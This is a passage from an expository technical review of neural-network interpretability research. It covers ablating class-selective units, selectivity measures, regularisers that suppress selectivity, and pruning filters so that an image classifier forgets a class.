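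Ranking units by measured effect is the more direct way to choose which ones to remove for a given class, but it requires another run of the test images for every unit, whereas a selectivity index requires only one run through the intact network. Each of the extra runs does measure the effect on all classes. Researchers who permanently prune filters to make a network forget a class face the same choice.

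Deleting a whole unit is also a crude way to separate classes that share a feature. If a network uses its snow unit for both ski resorts and snowy mountains, removing the unit affects both, whereas cutting only the connections from snow to ski resorts might spare the mountains. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) therefore studied individual weights. They froze a trained network and learned which weights to keep for a chosen task, with a penalty for every weight kept. The remaining weights were sufficient for that task.

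Researchers found weights in image classifiers that a single class depended on. Deleting these weights caused a large drop in accuracy on that class, although the researchers had expected such networks to share features heavily. The resulting mistakes also showed what classes had in common. When the weights for aeroplanes were deleted from a network trained on CIFAR-10, it tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which often appear against the same blue background.

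### Choosing units by what they respond to

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed whole groups of units chosen by their responses. They trained AlexNet on unlabeled ImageNet photographs by teaching it to tell images apart, then added a simple classifier to name each image's ImageNet category. To find face-selective units, they compared each unit's response to faces with its response to other kinds of picture, much as neuroscientists locate face-selective regions in a brain scan. They used the same method to find units selective for scenes, bodies and written words.

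Removing all the face-selective units lowered top-5 accuracy on the ten worst-hit categories by an average of 53.2 points. Prince and colleagues identified these categories with one set of images and measured the losses on another. ImageNet has no "face" category, and the largest losses were in several dog breeds and in objects usually photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. Removing the scene-selective units instead raised accuracy on the same ten categories by 2.4 points. Removing equally large random groups of units produced no such pattern.

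The more strongly a category activated a group of units in the intact network, the more its accuracy tended to fall after their removal, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy. Here, the units' responses were a useful guide to which categories would lose accuracy. But these groups were large and drawn from every layer, so they probably included many units that could otherwise have compensated for one another's removal. Faces are also a much broader category than one ImageNet class. Removing the face units to make the network worse at faces would also have made it worse at dogs.

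*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* reports a similar contrast in object-recognition networks. Removing emotion-selective units reduced emotion recognition performance by as much as 80%, with the greatest damage in the deeper layers. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

Removing a single feature can have little effect on a classifier's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines an aircraft classifier with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Suppressing any one of eight selected features across the whole image lowered the correct class's score by an average of 0.098, while suppressing random features had almost no effect. No suppression changed the classifier's answer.

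*What Do Neurons Listen To?*, also from 2026, tested small groups of neurons in an audio model that responded to two classes rather than one. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each and learned from unlabeled recordings. The researchers looked for neurons that became active for only a few classes of sound. In a set of acted speech, they found 22 neurons specific to both anger and happiness, two emotions that people tend to express with a lot of energy. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on both emotions and changed it only slightly for the others. Zeroing 22 random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes.

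The music test turned out differently. The researchers zeroed 26 neurons that responded to both classical music and jazz, which the intact system had recognised perfectly. They report that the system got better at recognising country and pop, and they mention no loss on classical or jazz. They suggest that it had misclassified some country and pop songs because it relied too much on these neurons. Zeroing 26 random neurons changed nothing, so the chosen neurons did affect how the system sorted music. But removing them apparently did not stop it from recognising the two genres they responded to.

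## How far does the answer depend on the measure, the layer and the number of units removed?

The answer depends on all three, and can reverse when they change. In small fully connected networks, Amjad and colleagues found that a neuron's information about the class seemed to be a useless or even misleading guide to its importance when they ranked the neurons of all layers together. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most informative and most selective neurons usually hurt the network's performance most.

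### Three ways to score a neuron

Amjad and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Their MNIST and FashionMNIST networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and their CIFAR-10 networks had four, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. Each result is an average over 50 networks with different random starting weights, or 35 for CIFAR-10.

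They first reduced every neuron's output to "on" or "off". A ReLU neuron counts as on if its output is above zero. Finer divisions led to much the same results. With $T$ for the neuron's state and $Y$ for the class of the image, they then calculated three scores:

- Entropy, $H(T) = -\sum_t P(t)\log_2 P(t)$, measures how much the neuron's state varies. It is 0 for a neuron that never changes and 1 bit for a neuron that is on for half of all images.
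- Mutual information, which the 2018 work also used, is $I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T|Y)$, where $H(T|Y)$ is the entropy that remains once the class is known.
- Kullback-Leibler selectivity, $\max_y \sum_t P(t|y)\log_2 \frac{P(t|y)}{P(t)}$, compares the neuron's behaviour on one class with its behaviour on all images, and takes the class for which the two differ most.

Three imaginary neurons show how far the scores can disagree. There are ten equally common classes, and all values are in bits.

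| The neuron is on for | Entropy | Mutual information | Kullback-Leibler selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| every image of one class and no others | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| every image of five classes and no others | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a random half of the images in each class | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Kullback-Leibler selectivity is the closest of the three to the class selectivity index, because it also favours neurons that respond to a single class. Entropy can't distinguish a neuron that responds to half the classes from one that activates at random.

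To test a score, the researchers ranked the neurons by it and ablated them cumulatively, starting with either the lowest-scoring or the highest-scoring. If the score tracks importance, removing low-scoring neurons should do less harm than removing random ones, and removing high-scoring neurons should do more.

### Pooling the layers can reverse the result

When ReLU neurons from both hidden layers were ranked together by mutual information on MNIST, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing random ones. The difference was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in networks trained with dropout. Ranking by Kullback-Leibler selectivity did slightly better than random on MNIST, but not in some of the other experiments.

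Neurons in the second layer tend to have much higher mutual information than neurons in the first. In the dropout networks, most first-layer neurons scored below every second-layer neuron, so removing the lowest-scoring neurons first removed almost all of the first layer before any of the second. This left the second layer with almost no input. In effect, the experiment compared the two layers and gave little evidence about which neurons within a layer matter.

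Amjad and colleagues describe the conflict with the 2018 results as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds inside every group reverses when someone pools the groups. Here is a made-up example with six units, where damage is the loss of overall accuracy in percentage points:

| Layer | Selectivity | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 4 |
| Early | 0.2 | 5 |
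| Early | 0.3 | 6 |
| Late | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Late | 0.7 | 1 |
| Late | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Within each layer, ablating a more selective unit does more damage, and the Spearman correlation between selectivity and damage is +1. But every late unit is more selective than every early unit, and ablating it does less damage than ablating any early unit. Across all six units the correlation is therefore −0.54, which would suggest that selective units matter less.

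When Amjad and colleagues tested each layer of ReLU networks separately, neurons with higher mutual information or Kullback-Leibler selectivity were generally more important. In the first layer of the FashionMNIST networks, for example, removing low-scoring neurons did less harm than random removal, and removing high-scoring ones did more. In the second layer of the same networks, however, removing the neurons with the lowest Kullback-Leibler selectivity also did more harm than random removal, although removing those with the highest did the most.

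### What Simpson's paradox leaves unexplained

The paradox can explain a negative correlation in pooled data, such as the −0.428 that Morcos and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, but not one within a single layer, which Kanda and colleagues found in AlexNet and VGG-19. The layer-by-layer check in the 2018 work also fits this explanation poorly, because it showed a negative relation in early layers and none in later ones, while the made-up example has a positive relation in both.

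Other differences between the experiments might also matter. Kanda's group removed one unit at a time from networks with 1,000 classes, while Amjad's group removed many units from networks with ten. An average over 1,000 classes can hide the effect of removing a one-class unit much more easily than an average over ten. None of these studies varied one of these factors while holding the rest fixed, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

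The positive result also depends on the kind of network. Amjad and colleagues found only a very weak relation in networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1. In networks trained with both batch normalisation and dropout, random removal did less harm than in the other networks, and the order of removal made little difference. They left convolutional networks to future work.

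The measured effect of batch normalisation on selectivity can also depend on the score used. Morcos and colleagues reported that it lowers the class selectivity index, but in Amjad's networks it raised mutual information and Kullback-Leibler selectivity. The networks also differed, so the scores may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

### Redundant neurons and neurons that work only together

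Amjad and colleagues describe two imaginary neurons with the same output for every image. Each carries plenty of information about the class, but the two are redundant, because adjusting the weights leading out of one could make up for removing the other.

Their opposite example is two neurons whose exclusive-or gives the class. An image belongs to class 1 if exactly one neuron is on, and to class 0 if both are on or both are off. If all four combinations are equally common, each neuron is on for half of the images in either class, so one neuron alone gives no information about the class, but the two together determine it. Information available only from the combination is called synergy.

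Suppose the identical neurons are on for class 1 only, and the network answers "class 1" if at least one of them is on. With two equally common classes, ablation to zero gives:

| | Identical neurons | Exclusive-or pair |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index of each neuron | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy with both neurons | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy after removing either one | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy after removing both | 50% | 50% |

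Removing either of the two identical neurons alone does no damage, although the network can't classify anything without the pair. In the exclusive-or pair, each neuron is essential despite having a selectivity index of 0. Adding up the losses from single ablations is misleading here too, because they sum to 100 percentage points, while removing both neurons lowers accuracy by only 50.

Having two identical neurons doesn't always protect a network against losing one of them. If the network answered "class 1" only when both were on, removing either would stop it from giving that answer, because the remaining weights stay the same after an ablation. A single ablation that does no damage may therefore be a sign of redundancy, but damage doesn't rule redundancy out.

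Amjad and colleagues found that individual neurons tended to carry more information about the class in deeper layers, even though the total in a layer cannot increase with depth. This is a reason to expect more redundancy in later layers. With ten equally common classes, a layer can carry at most 3.32 bits about the class, so if 100 neurons each carried half a bit, most of their combined 50 bits would have to be repetition.

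In the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, for example, they had to remove about 250 of the 500 neurons, starting with the highest scorers, to destroy the network's ability to classify. Yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy, so deleting a sufficient set of 100 neurons could leave a network that still works. In the third layer, by contrast, removing the roughly 70 active neurons disabled the network, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

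Meyes and colleagues looked for redundancy more directly, by removing pairs of units from their small digit classifier. Removing two units often did more damage than the separate removals added together. In one pair, losing the first unit alone had ruined recognition of 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s, while losing the second alone had affected almost only 1s. With both gone, the network misclassified more than half of all 6s that it had still recognised after losing either unit alone. Removing only the second unit would not have revealed that it was a backup for 6s.

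Removing two units together can also raise accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. Removing another pair raised accuracy on 5s by 5.16 percentage points, while removing each unit separately raised it by 3.14 and 0.45 points. Leavitt and Morcos accept that redundancy may make single-unit ablations hard to interpret, and mention the cumulative results as a hint that selectivity is beneficial.

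### Small removals and large ones

Small removals can make a layer look unimportant even if the network depends on it. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) removed 10% to 50% of the units in a single layer of three networks. The smaller removals barely changed accuracy, so the rest of the study used 50%, which was enough to show differences between classes. In one network, class 7 lost the most accuracy and class 3 the least, and some classes depended on the three convolutional layers more evenly than others did. A class's error rate before the removal did not significantly predict how much accuracy it lost.

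Layers also differ in how they respond to larger removals. Meyes and colleagues removed groups of similar filters from VGG-19, up to 25% of a layer at a time. Two of the deeper layers were much more sensitive than the rest. In some earlier layers, removing 25% of the filters did far more damage than removing 10%, while in another layer the increase made almost no difference.

Further training mostly repaired even large losses. After the researchers removed a quarter of the filters in one of the two most sensitive layers, one pass through the training images brought top-5 accuracy back to within a percentage point of the original. In a longer experiment, they alternated removal and training until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone, and top-5 accuracy still recovered to within four points. The damage therefore shows what the network was using at that moment, but a different set of filters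 may be able to take over. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) cites evidence that language models can partly compensate without any training, because later components partly restore the output after an earlier one is ablated.

### The measure of damage

In the 2018 experiments, the results already depended on whether accuracy was measured overall or on the class most harmed by removing a unit. Barrett and colleagues reported a correlation of about −0.22 between a unit's selectivity and the change in accuracy on that class. The relation is real but weak, as some highly selective units were critical for one class and many others were unimportant.

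When a network does more than one task, the measured effect of removing units also depends on which task is scored. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) removed random parts of networks that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, then scored the boxes and names separately. In one of these networks, DETR, decoder cross-attention brings information from the image into the final predictions. Removing 30% of this component in any one of its six blocks slightly improved the naming score, by up to 1.3 points, but generally made the boxes worse. Someone who checked only the naming score would conclude that the removed parts were harmful.

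The amount removed mattered here too. When the researchers removed parts of the same component from all six blocks at once, the score for boxes fell steadily as they removed more, and was down 26 points at 50% removal. The score for names stayed stable until that last step.

### Which units count as selective?

Which units count as selective depends on the measure. Gale and colleagues applied several measures to the same AlexNet units. One was precision, the largest share of a unit's 60 most activating images that belongs to a single class. In the second fully connected layer, only 14 of the 2,239 units they sampled had a precision above 0.9, while 1,487 had a class selectivity index above 0.9. An experimenter who removed every unit scoring above 0.9 would therefore remove under 1% of the sample using precision and two thirds of it using the class selectivity index.

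A unit can also have high precision and still be a poor detector. The Monarch butterfly unit with an index of 0.92 had a precision of 0.98, because 59 of its top 60 images showed Monarchs. But a threshold that admits only those 60 images misses about 95% of the Monarchs. Gale and colleagues also measured what share of a class's images activate a unit more strongly than any image from another class. The highest share for any unit was 8%.

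People's impressions are another measure, and they often disagree with the others. The researchers generated artificial images that strongly activated each unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object in common. For fewer than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers tested, at least 80% of volunteers thought they did. Volunteers saw dogs in the images for one of these units. The photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

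Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion depends on a strict definition of a detector, and they admit that the dispute is partly about terminology. A unit can miss most monarch butterflies and still help the network recognise them in combination with other units. Their results are more damaging to experiments that use a single selectivity score to decide which units to remove.

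Selecting units by a score can also produce a poor set, even if the score is accurate for each unit. Amjad and colleagues imagine a layer in which one class is so easy to recognise that every neuron has its highest Kullback-Leibler selectivity for that class. Keeping the top-ranked neurons might then leave a network that recognises this class and confuses all the others.

Researchers may be able to find important units without considering classes. Meyes and colleagues found that, in 20 digit classifiers, the units whose incoming weights had changed most from their random starting values tended to be the most important for overall accuracy.

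### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used networks from before 2020. Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between them. They still contain ordinary layers of units. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, examined the last such layer of a transformer trained on ImageNet, and started from importance instead of selectivity. For each of 100 classes, Zhang picked the 50 units with the largest estimated effect on the class's score:

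$$\left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_u}\,(h_u - \bar h_u)\right|$$

Here $z_c$ is the score for class $c$, $h_u$ is the unit's activation and $\bar h_u$ is its mean. The derivative is the rate at which the score changes with the activation, so the product estimates how much setting the activation to its mean would change the score. This estimate assumes the rate is constant, and it can be wrong if the rate varies.

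These units separated their class from the rest quite well, with an average score of 0.853 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they were far from responding to only one class. Their activity over classes had an entropy of 3.23 nats, the same as that of a unit that responds equally to about 25 classes. The maximum for 1,000 classes is 6.91 nats.

Many of the important units also lowered the class's score when they were active. A direct comparison of activations gave an average of 0.351, where a value below 0.5 means that a typical image of the class activates the unit less than a typical other image does. A search for the units most active on a class would miss these units, even though they affect the classification.

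After two more passes through the training images, without any pruning, units chosen in the same way separated their classes less well, with an average of 0.773 instead of 0.853. Overall accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 81.6%. Comparing units before and after pruning can therefore mislead if only the pruned network had extra training.

Zhang also searched the whole transformer for a set of components that could roughly reproduce its decisions about one class, with all other components fixed at their means. These sets held 15% of the components on average, or about 11,000. Two searches for the same class found sets of similar size, but only about 65% of their combined components were in both. This would be expected if several overlapping sets can roughly reproduce the decisions, although some of the difference may come from the search itself.

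### Is the damage due to what was removed?

Ablating a unit removes its information, but it also disturbs the signal that later layers receive. Kousar and Zia tried to separate these effects in MambaVision, a network that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence and keep a running summary. They replaced the output of one block at a time with its mean. As a control, they made a change of exactly the same size in the same place, but shuffled which channels it affected. If performance drops because the block's information is lost, the real ablation should do more damage than the shuffled one.

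In the smallest MambaVision model, real ablations and their shuffled controls had almost the same effect on accuracy, with an average difference of 0.016 percentage points over 12 blocks. Ablating the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, while shuffling it lowered accuracy by 1.29 points, so its high rank seems to reflect a sensitive position in the network. The test could detect lost information in DeiT-Small, a transformer without Mamba blocks, where a real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than its control.

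The difference in MambaVision is small partly because removing any single block had little effect, about a third of a point on average. Removing the six attention blocks one at a time caused losses that added up to about 3 points, while removing all six at once caused a loss of 20.6 points. Shuffled changes to all six, matched so that they added up in the same way as the real ones, caused a loss of only 7.8 points. So the blocks carried important information, but other blocks could largely make up for the loss of any one.

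These were whole blocks, so the experiment doesn't show whether class-selective units matter. Kousar and Zia use "selectivity" in a different sense, to mean a Mamba block's ability to adjust what it stores and reads out according to the input. They tested this by fixing those adjustments at average values. Accuracy fell by at most 0.23 points when they did this in one block, and by 1.14 points when they did it in all six Mamba blocks.

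## Do networks need class-selective units?

Image classifiers can do without most of the class selectivity they normally learn. Leavitt and Morcos showed this in *Selectivity considered harmful* by discouraging selective units from forming during training. One of their networks became more accurate. However, later work on a deeper network found that strongly suppressing selectivity from the start of training did real harm.

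To find out whether networks need class-selective units, researchers have to stop the units from forming during training. Ablating them in a trained network cannot settle the question, because the rest of the network has already adapted to them. A network that never had selective units might have learned to recognise the class in another way. Ablation can also hide a unit's usefulness if other units do the same job.

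### Putting selectivity into the training goal

Leavitt and Morcos added a second term to the loss, the number that training tries to lower:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. $\hat{y}_c$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, so the term is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right class. The second term is the selectivity regulariser, in which $\mu_{SI}$ is the mean class selectivity index of the network's units. Leavitt and Morcos averaged within each layer and then across layers, so that the later layers, which have more units, would not dominate the mean.

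The second term penalizes selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and rewards it when $\alpha$ is positive. When $\alpha$ is zero, training is ordinary. Suppose a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.5, for a classification loss of 0.69, and has a mean selectivity of 0.35. With $\alpha = -1$, its total loss is 0.69 + 0.35 = 1.04. Lowering its selectivity to 0.22 would reduce the total loss by 0.13 if the classification loss stayed the same.

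Leavitt and Morcos did not apply the regulariser to the output layer, which is class-selective by design. For each value of $\alpha$, they trained 20 networks from different random starting weights.

### Less selectivity, with little or no loss of accuracy

Their main experiment used ResNet18 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small pictures. These are the results on new images:

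| $\alpha$ | Mean selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary training |

Accuracy declined once the mean selectivity fell below about 0.10.

Even under ordinary training, the average unit was not very selective. With 200 classes, a unit that is equally active for about 97 classes and silent for the rest scores 0.35, and one active for about 128 scores 0.22. The regulariser therefore mostly reduced the selectivity of units that were only mildly selective to begin with, and the mean alone doesn't show what happened to any units that resembled cat neurons.

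The results for ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, are more informative. Reducing its mean selectivity from 0.22 by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20, to about 0.01, lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. With a mean that low, no more than a few percent of the units can have had an index above 0.5. A network modelled on VGG16 lost only about one percentage point of accuracy when its mean selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.03.

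These experiments are better evidence that selectivity is unnecessary than that it is harmful, since only ResNet18 gained accuracy. Many training penalties improve a network's accuracy on new images by making it harder to memorise the training images, and the selectivity penalty may have worked partly this way.

The effect of penalising selectivity also depended on the layer. Penalising it in only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and had little or no effect on ResNet20's. Penalising it in only the last three layers raised ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a percentage point at best and lowered ResNet20's. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

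### Did selectivity just move into combinations of units?

A network could satisfy the penalty and still keep its class-selective signals by spreading each one across several units. For example, a network with only two classes might have one unit, $a$, for cats and another, $b$, for dogs. Each outputs 1 for its own class and 0 for the other, so each has an index of 1. If they are replaced with two units that output $2a + b$ and $a + 2b$, each new unit outputs 2 for one class and 1 for the other, so its index is only 0.33. The next layer can still recover $a$ exactly by doubling the first output, subtracting the second and dividing by three.

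Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. The first was canonical correlation analysis, which compares two layers' activity on the same images and ignores any reversible linear mixing like the one above. Networks with different random starting weights always differ somewhat, so the researchers first measured the distance between networks trained with the same penalty. If the penalty only mixed the units, penalised networks should be about as far from ordinary networks as from one another. They were further from ordinary networks at every penalty tested in ResNet20, and at all but the weakest in ResNet18. Mixing therefore can't explain the whole change, but this check doesn't show that selectivity was what changed.

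For the second check, the researchers measured selectivity directly by searching each layer for the rotation of the axes that produced the most selective combinations of units. The search found less selectivity when the penalty had been stronger. It always found more than the individual units had, as expected from a search for the most selective combinations.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the measured selectivity of combinations of units was almost the same whatever the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that this may be because these layers are close to the output. Output neurons have to tell the classes apart using weighted sums of their inputs, so some combination of those inputs has to carry the class information. These networks could therefore manage with less selective units near the output, but the combinations apparently had to stay about as selective.

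### Raising selectivity

Rewarding selectivity significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy, even at the smallest reward tested, $\alpha = 0.1$. At $\alpha = 5$, accuracy was down to about 25%. ResNet20's accuracy fell even faster as $\alpha$ increased.

The evidence counts against two less interesting explanations for the drop in accuracy. First, ResNet20 developed many dead units under the reward, which could have lowered accuracy by leaving fewer working units. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with leaky ReLU, an activation function that lets through a fraction of each negative value, so that units cannot get stuck at zero. The dead units disappeared, but accuracy still collapsed. Second, units might have had high selectivity scores because they were inactive for nearly every image and weakly active for a few. But at $\alpha = 0.7$, when ResNet20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy,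 most of its units still responded to over 80% of the images.

This doesn't mean that selective units harm an ordinary network. The reward pushes units in every hidden layer towards single classes, even in early layers, where edge detectors serve many classes. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studied monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature of the input, in very small models. When each input contained only a few of the possible features, steering training towards a different solution made the models more monosemantic with no loss of performance.

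### Selectivity and damaged images

Class selectivity also affects a network's accuracy on altered images. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, applied the same regulariser and tested the networks on pictures with common kinds of damage, such as blur. Penalising selectivity helped with all 15 kinds. At $\alpha = -2$, it raised ResNet18's accuracy on damaged Tiny ImageNet pictures from 13.5% to 17%. The results were similar after the researchers controlled for accuracy on undamaged pictures.

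Networks with lower selectivity were, however, easier to fool with adversarial attacks, which use the network's own weights to calculate small pixel changes that will make it fail. Small changes to the image altered their outputs more, and their units were more consistently easy to disturb. In highly selective networks, a unit that was easy to disturb on one image might be hard to disturb on another. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that attacks, unlike ordinary damage, target the combinations of units that carry class information.

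The relation also held in reverse. Training with AugMix, a technique for making networks robust to ordinary image damage, lowered selectivity. Training on adversarial attacks raised it, and stronger attacks raised it more. Selectivity made no difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. So selectivity seems useful, at least against deliberate attacks, though reducing it helps with ordinary image damage.

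### Why do networks learn selective units at all?

It is odd that networks learn so much class selectivity if they can manage with so little. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. They trained ResNet-50, which has four successive groups of layers called modules, on the full ImageNet and measured selectivity after every epoch, or pass through the training images.

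Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch, when the network had seen only about a fifth of the images. Over the next few epochs it fell and then levelled off in the first three modules, but it stayed high in the last, at about 0.7.

The researchers then ablated units at different points in training, either starting with the most selective or in random order. In the first three modules, removing selective units did more damage early in training than later, though the trend was less clear in the second module. Even when this damage peaked early in training, removing random units did more. In the last module, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

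The result for the last module differs from the 2018 finding that selectivity and damage were unrelated in later layers. Morcos and colleagues had removed one unit at a time, whereas Ranadive's group removed progressively more, which leaves less redundancy to compensate for the loss.

To test whether the early peak matters, Ranadive and colleagues applied the selectivity regulariser to the first three modules, with a strong penalty of $\alpha = -20$. Applying it from the start clearly reduced accuracy on both training and new images. Applying it from epoch 5 onwards made almost no difference. Networks whose penalty started after one, two, three or four epochs also did about as well as unpenalised ones, so only the first epoch seemed to be critical.

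With $\alpha = -20$, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss. An untrained network that gives all 1,000 classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of 6.9, so the penalty can initially be as large as the classification loss. The same penalty did almost no harm when it was introduced later, so its size alone can't explain the harm. A network that has already learned useful features may adapt to the penalty better than an untrained one. With $\alpha = -1$, the value that gave ResNet18 its best result on Tiny ImageNet, introducing the penalty early made little difference.

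The damage from missing the early peak was also reversible. A network penalised from the start never caught up in 60 epochs if the penalty stayed on, but it recovered by about epoch 20 if the researchers switched the penalty off after the first four epochs.

Ranadive and colleagues speculate that selective units serve as a crude shortcut early in training, though they say the reason selectivity helps at this stage is still unknown. In the early epochs, the activity of the first module closely resembled that of the last, which suggests that the layers between them did little more than pass signals along. Later layers could then use rough class signals from earlier layers until the network learned something better. If so, many of the selective units in the early layers of a finished network are left over from this stage. Increasing selectivity during the early epochs didn't help either, and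 even a mild reward for selectivity lowered accuracy.

Two smaller networks, ResNet18 and ResNet34, had an early peak only in their last two modules. They also did worse when the penalty began at the start of training than at epoch 5.

### How training methods spread class information

Ordinary training methods also change selectivity, often unintentionally. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales each unit's signals using their mean and spread over the current batch of images. Morcos and colleagues found that a large fraction of feature maps were highly selective in CIFAR-10 networks trained without it. Batch normalisation lowered selectivity but raised the average feature map's information about the class, which suggests that single feature maps were helping with several classes. Networks trained with it also withstood cumulative ablation much better.

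*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* found a matching effect on single classes. Adding batch normalisation to all five convolutional layers of the scene-trained AlexNet left its overall accuracy about the same, but removing a single unit did less damage to the worst-hit class than it had without batch normalisation.

Channel dropout, which drops whole feature maps, had a stronger effect. The researchers applied it to the fifth convolutional layer, dropping half the feature maps for each training batch. The network could then no longer safely rely on a single unit in that layer to recognise a class, and removing any one unit from the trained network did far less damage to the worst-hit class. The layer also contained far fewer units that matched a recognisable concept. In the fourth layer, which had no dropout, removing a unit did more damage to its worst-hit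 class than before, apparently because some of the dependence on single units had moved down a layer.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that several widely used methods, including dropout, batch normalisation and training on unlabelled data, reduce selectivity without reducing performance. The channel dropout experiment is a partial exception, because that network was 2% less accurate. These results mean that the bed unit's importance for recognising youth hostels depended on how that AlexNet was trained, as well as on what youth hostels look like.

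### Selectivity in larger models

Researchers disagree about whether larger models become less selective. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) propose in *Learning from Emergence* that larger models perform better partly because of a decline in monosemantic neurons. When they switched off a French-responsive neuron in language models of three sizes, the loss on French text rose less in the larger models. This smaller rise could also mean that larger models have more neurons to fall back on. Wang and colleagues then designed a training method that discourages monosemantic neurons, and report good results on language, image and physics simulation tasks.

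Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that neurons in the same model can follow different trends. They studied "Rosetta neurons", which have a close counterpart in an independently trained model. To find them, they ran the same inputs through two models and kept the pairs, one neuron from each model, in which each neuron's activity was the other's closest match. The language models had up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the vision models up to 5 billion.

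The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would have only three to five times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall by about half to two-thirds. But the Rosetta neurons became more selective as models grew, while the others stayed unselective or became less selective. The average selectivity of all neurons could therefore fall even while a growing number of them became more specialised.

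Dravid's group offers a mathematical explanation. A model has to represent more features than it has neurons, so most features share neurons with others. Let $s_r$ measure how well a single neuron isolates feature $r$, and let $w_r$ be the feature's importance, which falls as $r^{-\beta}$ down the ranking, with $\beta$ greater than 1. A model with $N$ neurons then chooses the values of $s_r$ that

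$$\text{maximise} \sum_r w_r \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings smaller and smaller gains. In the solution, the most important features get nearly clean neurons and the rest share. The number of well-isolated features grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, which is slower than $N$. An exponent of 0.6, for example, corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.7.

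This explanation assumes that isolating a feature in one neuron helps the model. The regulariser experiments give reason to doubt that for classes. The two studies also measured different things. For vision models, Dravid and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the 20 images that most activated a neuron shared one visual feature. A neuron that responds to wheels would pass this test but could have a low class selectivity index, because wheels appear in many classes. Dravid and colleagues also didn't ablate the neurons, so their results don't show how much the models depend on them.

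### What "not necessary" means for an existing network

The evidence that class selectivity is unnecessary comes from convolutional image classifiers, and Leavitt and Morcos, as well as Ranadive's group, warn that it may not extend to other tasks. The evidence also covers only selectivity for classes. A network with a low mean class selectivity index can still have units that respond sharply to features such as snow or wheels, and it may well need them.

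A trained network can depend on its class-selective units even if it could have learned the same task without them. Someone could probably train an AlexNet to recognise youth hostels without a bed unit, but an AlexNet that had learned one lost 23 points on youth hostels when the unit was removed. Removing a class from an existing network therefore depends on which units that network uses, and training affects how many there are. Channel dropout spreads a class over many units, while other methods deliberately confine a capability to chosen parameters so that it can be deleted later.

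## Can a classifier be made to forget a class by pruning filters?

Pruning filters can stop an image classifier from recognising a chosen class while it still recognises the others. Unlike ablation, which is reversible, pruning deletes the filters permanently. Most pruning methods then fine-tune the network on images of the other classes to repair the damage, and this training explains much of the forgetting. Pruning has also worked without fine-tuning, most clearly in networks that researchers had trained to keep their filters distinct.

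### Why forget a class, and why not retrain?

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) let people demand that a company erase their data. Deleting the files does not remove what a network has already learned from them. In a face recognition system each class may be one person, so erasing that person's data can mean making the network forget a class. *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives two other reasons to forget a class, which are that its data may be out of date or may have biased the network.

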